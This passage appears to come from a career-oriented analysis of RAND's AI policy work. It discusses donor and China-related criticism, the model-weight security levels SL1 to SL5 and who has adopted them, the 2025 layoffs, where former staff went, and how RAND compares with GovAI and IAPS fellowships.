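Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress has little attention to spare for technology and might use it up on "speculative science fiction". Raji feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

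Hiday replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. RAND has done at least some of both. In April 2024 it published a paper on how generative AI could spread false information, which Cruz then cited as evidence that RAND supported censorship.

### The criticism over China

Critics on the left object instead that RAND treats AI as a contest with China and so makes a dangerous race more likely. This objection has some merit. American competitiveness was part of TASP's stated aim, and two of Open Philanthropy's gifts helped pay for a centre on China. If American officials constantly hear that they must stay ahead, they may be less willing to slow down or negotiate, which would conflict with the donor's concern about catastrophe.

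But a government can also use expertise on China to avoid misunderstandings or to work out which agreements Beijing might accept. Donors may not be the main source of any hawkishness at RAND, which has worked for the US military since 1946 and still gets most of its money from federal agencies. A critic asking why RAND sees China as a rival should look at those clients at least as closely as at Open Philanthropy.

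### The dispute since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the reporting rules that RAND helped draft are no longer in force, but the argument about donors has continued. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* covered Matheny's time in the White House, before he joined RAND. He had brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from the Georgetown centre, to help with AI policy, under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits.

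Buchanan went on to help design limits on advanced chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. Critics see a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy paid for almost all the centre's work and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. However, the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary each month. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already share their views.

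To deal with part of the problem, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

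## Arguments for and against RAND as a career step

Two of RAND's main attractions are the jobs people move on to and its access to people in power. The White House drafts that got RAND into trouble also showed how close that access could be for its AI researchers. The arguments against working there are that most posts at CAST are temporary, RAND laid off staff in 2025, and its researchers have less freedom to campaign than they would at an advocacy group.

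Former fellows have published very little about what the work was like, so much of the evidence comes from RAND's own advertisements and from organisations with some connection to it.

### The report on model weights

The best evidence of RAND's influence on AI is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which covers how companies can prevent theft of their models. RAND (2024) focused on the weights because they are expensive to train. A thief who has them can run the model cheaply, without restrictions or monitoring.

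The report has six authors: Sella Nevo, Jeff Alstott, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley of RAND, and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* puts the number of distinct ways to attack the weights at 38. The team estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop:

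- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** organised cybercriminals and insiders
- **SL4:** routine operations by the most capable states
- **SL5:** those states' top-priority operations

The report also suggests specific measures for each level, but its authors warned that these were not a complete standard.

### Who has used the levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels to set out how well companies should protect their most capable models. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. For models that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, Google added its own level, "2+". Google adopted RAND's goals but not its specific measures, and says its recommendations will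 work only if the whole industry follows them.

Anthropic has taken a similar position. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company names RAND's SL4 in its security recommendations for the industry.

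Other companies have shown less interest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve AI developers' policies, eleven of which cover the security of model weights. In the security passages METR quotes, only Google DeepMind and Magic, a company that builds coding models, cite RAND. METR made the comparison before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The most ambitious follow-up comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofint founded in March 2025 and named after RAND's top security level, which it wants AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft standard would keep the most sensitive models on networks with no outside connection, in buildings that meet many of the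 standards for handling classified intelligence. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their help.

The evidence of government use is weaker. Government specialists contributed to both RAND's report and the task force's draft. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise adequate cybersecurity. However, the passages METR quotes from the two texts do not mention RAND's levels. RAND said in a 2025 advertisement that the White House and the EU and UK governments regularly used TASP's research, but did not say which decisions the research had affected.

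RAND has clearly given parts of the industry a common vocabulary for security, but it is far less clear how much harder the report has made it to steal any company's models.

### What a typical researcher could expect

This was an unusually successful report by unusually senior people. Nevo and Alstott each ran a RAND centre when it came out, and SecurityWeek identified Lahav as his company's chief executive. A new resident would struggle to get interviews with 14 senior people at AI companies.

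The timing also helped, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first safety policies in late 2023 and companies needed a way to explain to outsiders how secure they were. RAND consulted Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Vijay Bolina, then Google DeepMind's security chief, among others. Both of their companies later used the levels, and the interviews may have made that easier.

But junior researchers can join a successful line of work they didn't start. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same approach to the methods and know-how behind AI systems. These can be harder to protect than weights, because someone can give away an important idea in a short conversation. The team found 44 ways an attacker could obtain such knowledge. Of the six authors, only Nevo and Bradley had been on the 2024 team.

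Most policy research has a much less visible effect. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, lists RAND among the top places to do this work. It also reports several experts' warning that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a particular piece of research made the difference. 80,000 Hours' recommendation of RAND isn't fully independent, because both organisations have received money from Coefficient Giving.

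A typical resident should therefore expect some contact with officials but no traceable effect on policy. Residents probably have a better chance of such an effect on a team that officials or companies already consult, so candidates may want to ask at interview who requested the team's last few briefings and what they did with them.

### Where former staff go

RAND's July 2025 advertisement lists places where former TASP staff went to work. In the US government, these include the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. Others include the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and OpenAI.

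RAND does not say how many people went to each place or how many left in total. The list therefore shows that these moves are possible, but not what share of the people who leave make them.

Public profiles of individual researchers help a little:

- **Christian Chung** had worked for more than a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government and was a doctoral student at Princeton. In 2024 he completed a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and planned to go on to a TASP fellowship, according to IAPS.
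- **Ashley Lin** had done research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Special Competitive Studies Project and US Southern Command before she became a RAND fellow, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*.
- **Mauricio Baker**, who researches AI policy at RAND and Oxford, had worked as a contractor for OpenAI and taken a master's in computer science at Stanford. His profile appears in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, because he has also mentored fellows there.

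All three people profiled had good credentials before they came to RAND, and none of the profiles covers a later job. People like them might have reached the White House or an AI company anyway. RAND probably still helps, since it gives them publications and contact with officials, but readers who credit it with every job on its list of destinations will overestimate the benefit.

IAPS has been more open about its results, publishing the next steps of all twelve fellows from its first cohort, in 2024. Three joined The Future Society, a nonprofit whose projects they had worked on during the fellowship. One went to Microsoft and another to GovAI. Two were continuing existing work, one at a US cybersecurity agency and the other at the UN, and one was still planning to look for a role in UK AI policy. The group is small, but applicants can see the ordinary outcomes as well as the best ones. RAND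 could publish something similar without naming anyone.

RAND's list is also less useful to people who aren't US citizens. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says most federal roles require citizenship, so the relevant part of the list for non-citizens is the companies and the British and European bodies.

### The October 2025 layoffs

On 21 October 2025, RAND notified California that it would lay off 73 people at its Santa Monica headquarters. They were among 192 people who lost their jobs across RAND, just over 11 percent of its workforce. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) reports that the local cuts covered 43 job titles and included seven policy analysts, five policy researchers, five behavioural or social scientists and three engineers. The local cuts took effect on 2 November, 12 days after RAND notified the state.

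RAND's spokesman, Jeremy Rawitch, called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said RAND was "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago". He explained the size of the cut better than its cause. Pressure on federal work is a plausible cause, since RAND's revenue from contracts and grants had been flat that year, but this is a guess.

CAST was three weeks old at the time, and RAND kept hiring for it. In late November RAND advertised for researchers on subjects such as AI chips and export controls, still under the name TASP, and it advertised more CAST jobs in early 2026. The published job titles don't identify anyone's division, so some of the 192 may have worked at CAST. But RAND was evidently willing to add AI researchers while it cut jobs elsewhere, probably because donors were paying for them.

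The layoffs weaken the usual case for a regular post, because a permanent contract gives little protection if RAND's federal work shrinks. A resident whose salary comes from a gift that RAND has already received may be just as safe for two or three years. After that the resident is worse off, because the job ends unless RAND finds more money and chooses to renew the position.

RAND could also end a fixed-term contract early, so candidates should ask about the notice period as well as funding. They should start looking for their next job well before their final year ends. They shouldn't count on government for stability, because 80,000 Hours warns that AI policy jobs there often have low job security and high turnover.

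### Limits on the work

RAND's focus on national security affects which questions researchers can pursue. Someone who mainly wants to study copyright or bias would probably be a poor fit for CAST. But the focus still allows a range of topics, including cooperation between countries. In July 2025, the suggested topics for policy residents included international coordination, planning for a loss of control over AI, and help for American industry. Baker studies how countries could verify that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. Residents had "some ability" to match projects to their interests, so a candidate with a firm research agenda should discuss it before accepting.

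Residents who can't get a security clearance can't join classified projects and may have less contact with the officials who run them.

All RAND research reports go through peer review, which delays publication. The report on model weights had two reviewers, one at RAND and one at another think tank, the Center for a New American Security. The team published an interim version in 2023 and the final report in 2024. AI changes a lot in a year, and a researcher who wants to respond to each new model would be happier writing a blog. RAND staff also write commentaries and brief officials directly, which is quicker. For someone early in a career, detailed criticism from specialists may be worth the wait.

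Nonpartisanship is a bigger problem for people who want to campaign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for instance, describe the protection an AI company would need against each kind of attacker, but leave companies to decide which of their ideas to protect. This could frustrate a researcher who believes governments should force companies to act.

That restraint probably also helps RAND's work spread. Google and Anthropic are competitors, and each company might have been slower to use a scale from a group that was campaigning against that company. A separate nonprofit is trying to get companies to SL5, and it can press for that goal in a way RAND would not. Someone who cares most about changing company behaviour might prefer to work there and use RAND's research.

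Some applicants will also worry that RAND is too big and slow. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny was asked how a large organisation keeps different disciplines working together. He replied that early RAND already had about 500 employees and that Bell Labs had about 15,000 in the mid-1960s, and he argued that innovative groups often sit inside large institutions and use their infrastructure. He is not a neutral judge, but CAST is small enough for this to be plausible. People who recently left RAND could tell applicants how long it took them to publish a report.

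### Who should choose RAND, and who should try a short fellowship

The argument from access is strongest for people with a skill that an existing team needs, such as security engineering or knowledge of AI chips. It should matter less to someone who wants to build an independent reputation quickly, because RAND's best-known work comes from teams with senior leaders.

The jobs people have gone on to after RAND should appeal most to US citizens who want to enter government and have little policy experience. Someone who has spent ten years in a federal agency has less to gain. The risk of losing the job matters more to people who have dependants or a visa tied to their employer than to people who plan to leave after three years.

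A short fellowship is usually the better first step for people who aren't yet sure they like policy research. For example, a software engineer with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and no background in policy would fall three years short of the minimum for a policy residency at CAST. Neither GovAI nor IAPS would rule her out on those grounds.

If a researcher has the right to work in the United States and a question of her own, GovAI suits her better. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* says that fellows choose their own topic and spend three months in Washington with a supervisor. The stipend is $21,000. If she has no US work rights or can't move, she could do most of the IAPS fellowship remotely, for $18,000 over three months. She would still need to spend the first two weeks in Washington, and she would normally join a project her mentor was already running. Both programmes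 have closed applications for early 2027, so she would have to wait for a later round.

By contrast, a researcher with a doctorate, a clear specialism and an offer of a three-year residency would need a good reason to take three months at GovAI instead, most likely that they want to choose their own research question. The residency pays better than either fellowship and gives them time to finish a substantial project.

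The engineer could start elsewhere and still apply to RAND later. IAPS lists RAND among the organizations that have hired its former fellows, and after three months at IAPS she would have a piece of policy work to show and a much better idea of whether she wanted to do three more years of it.
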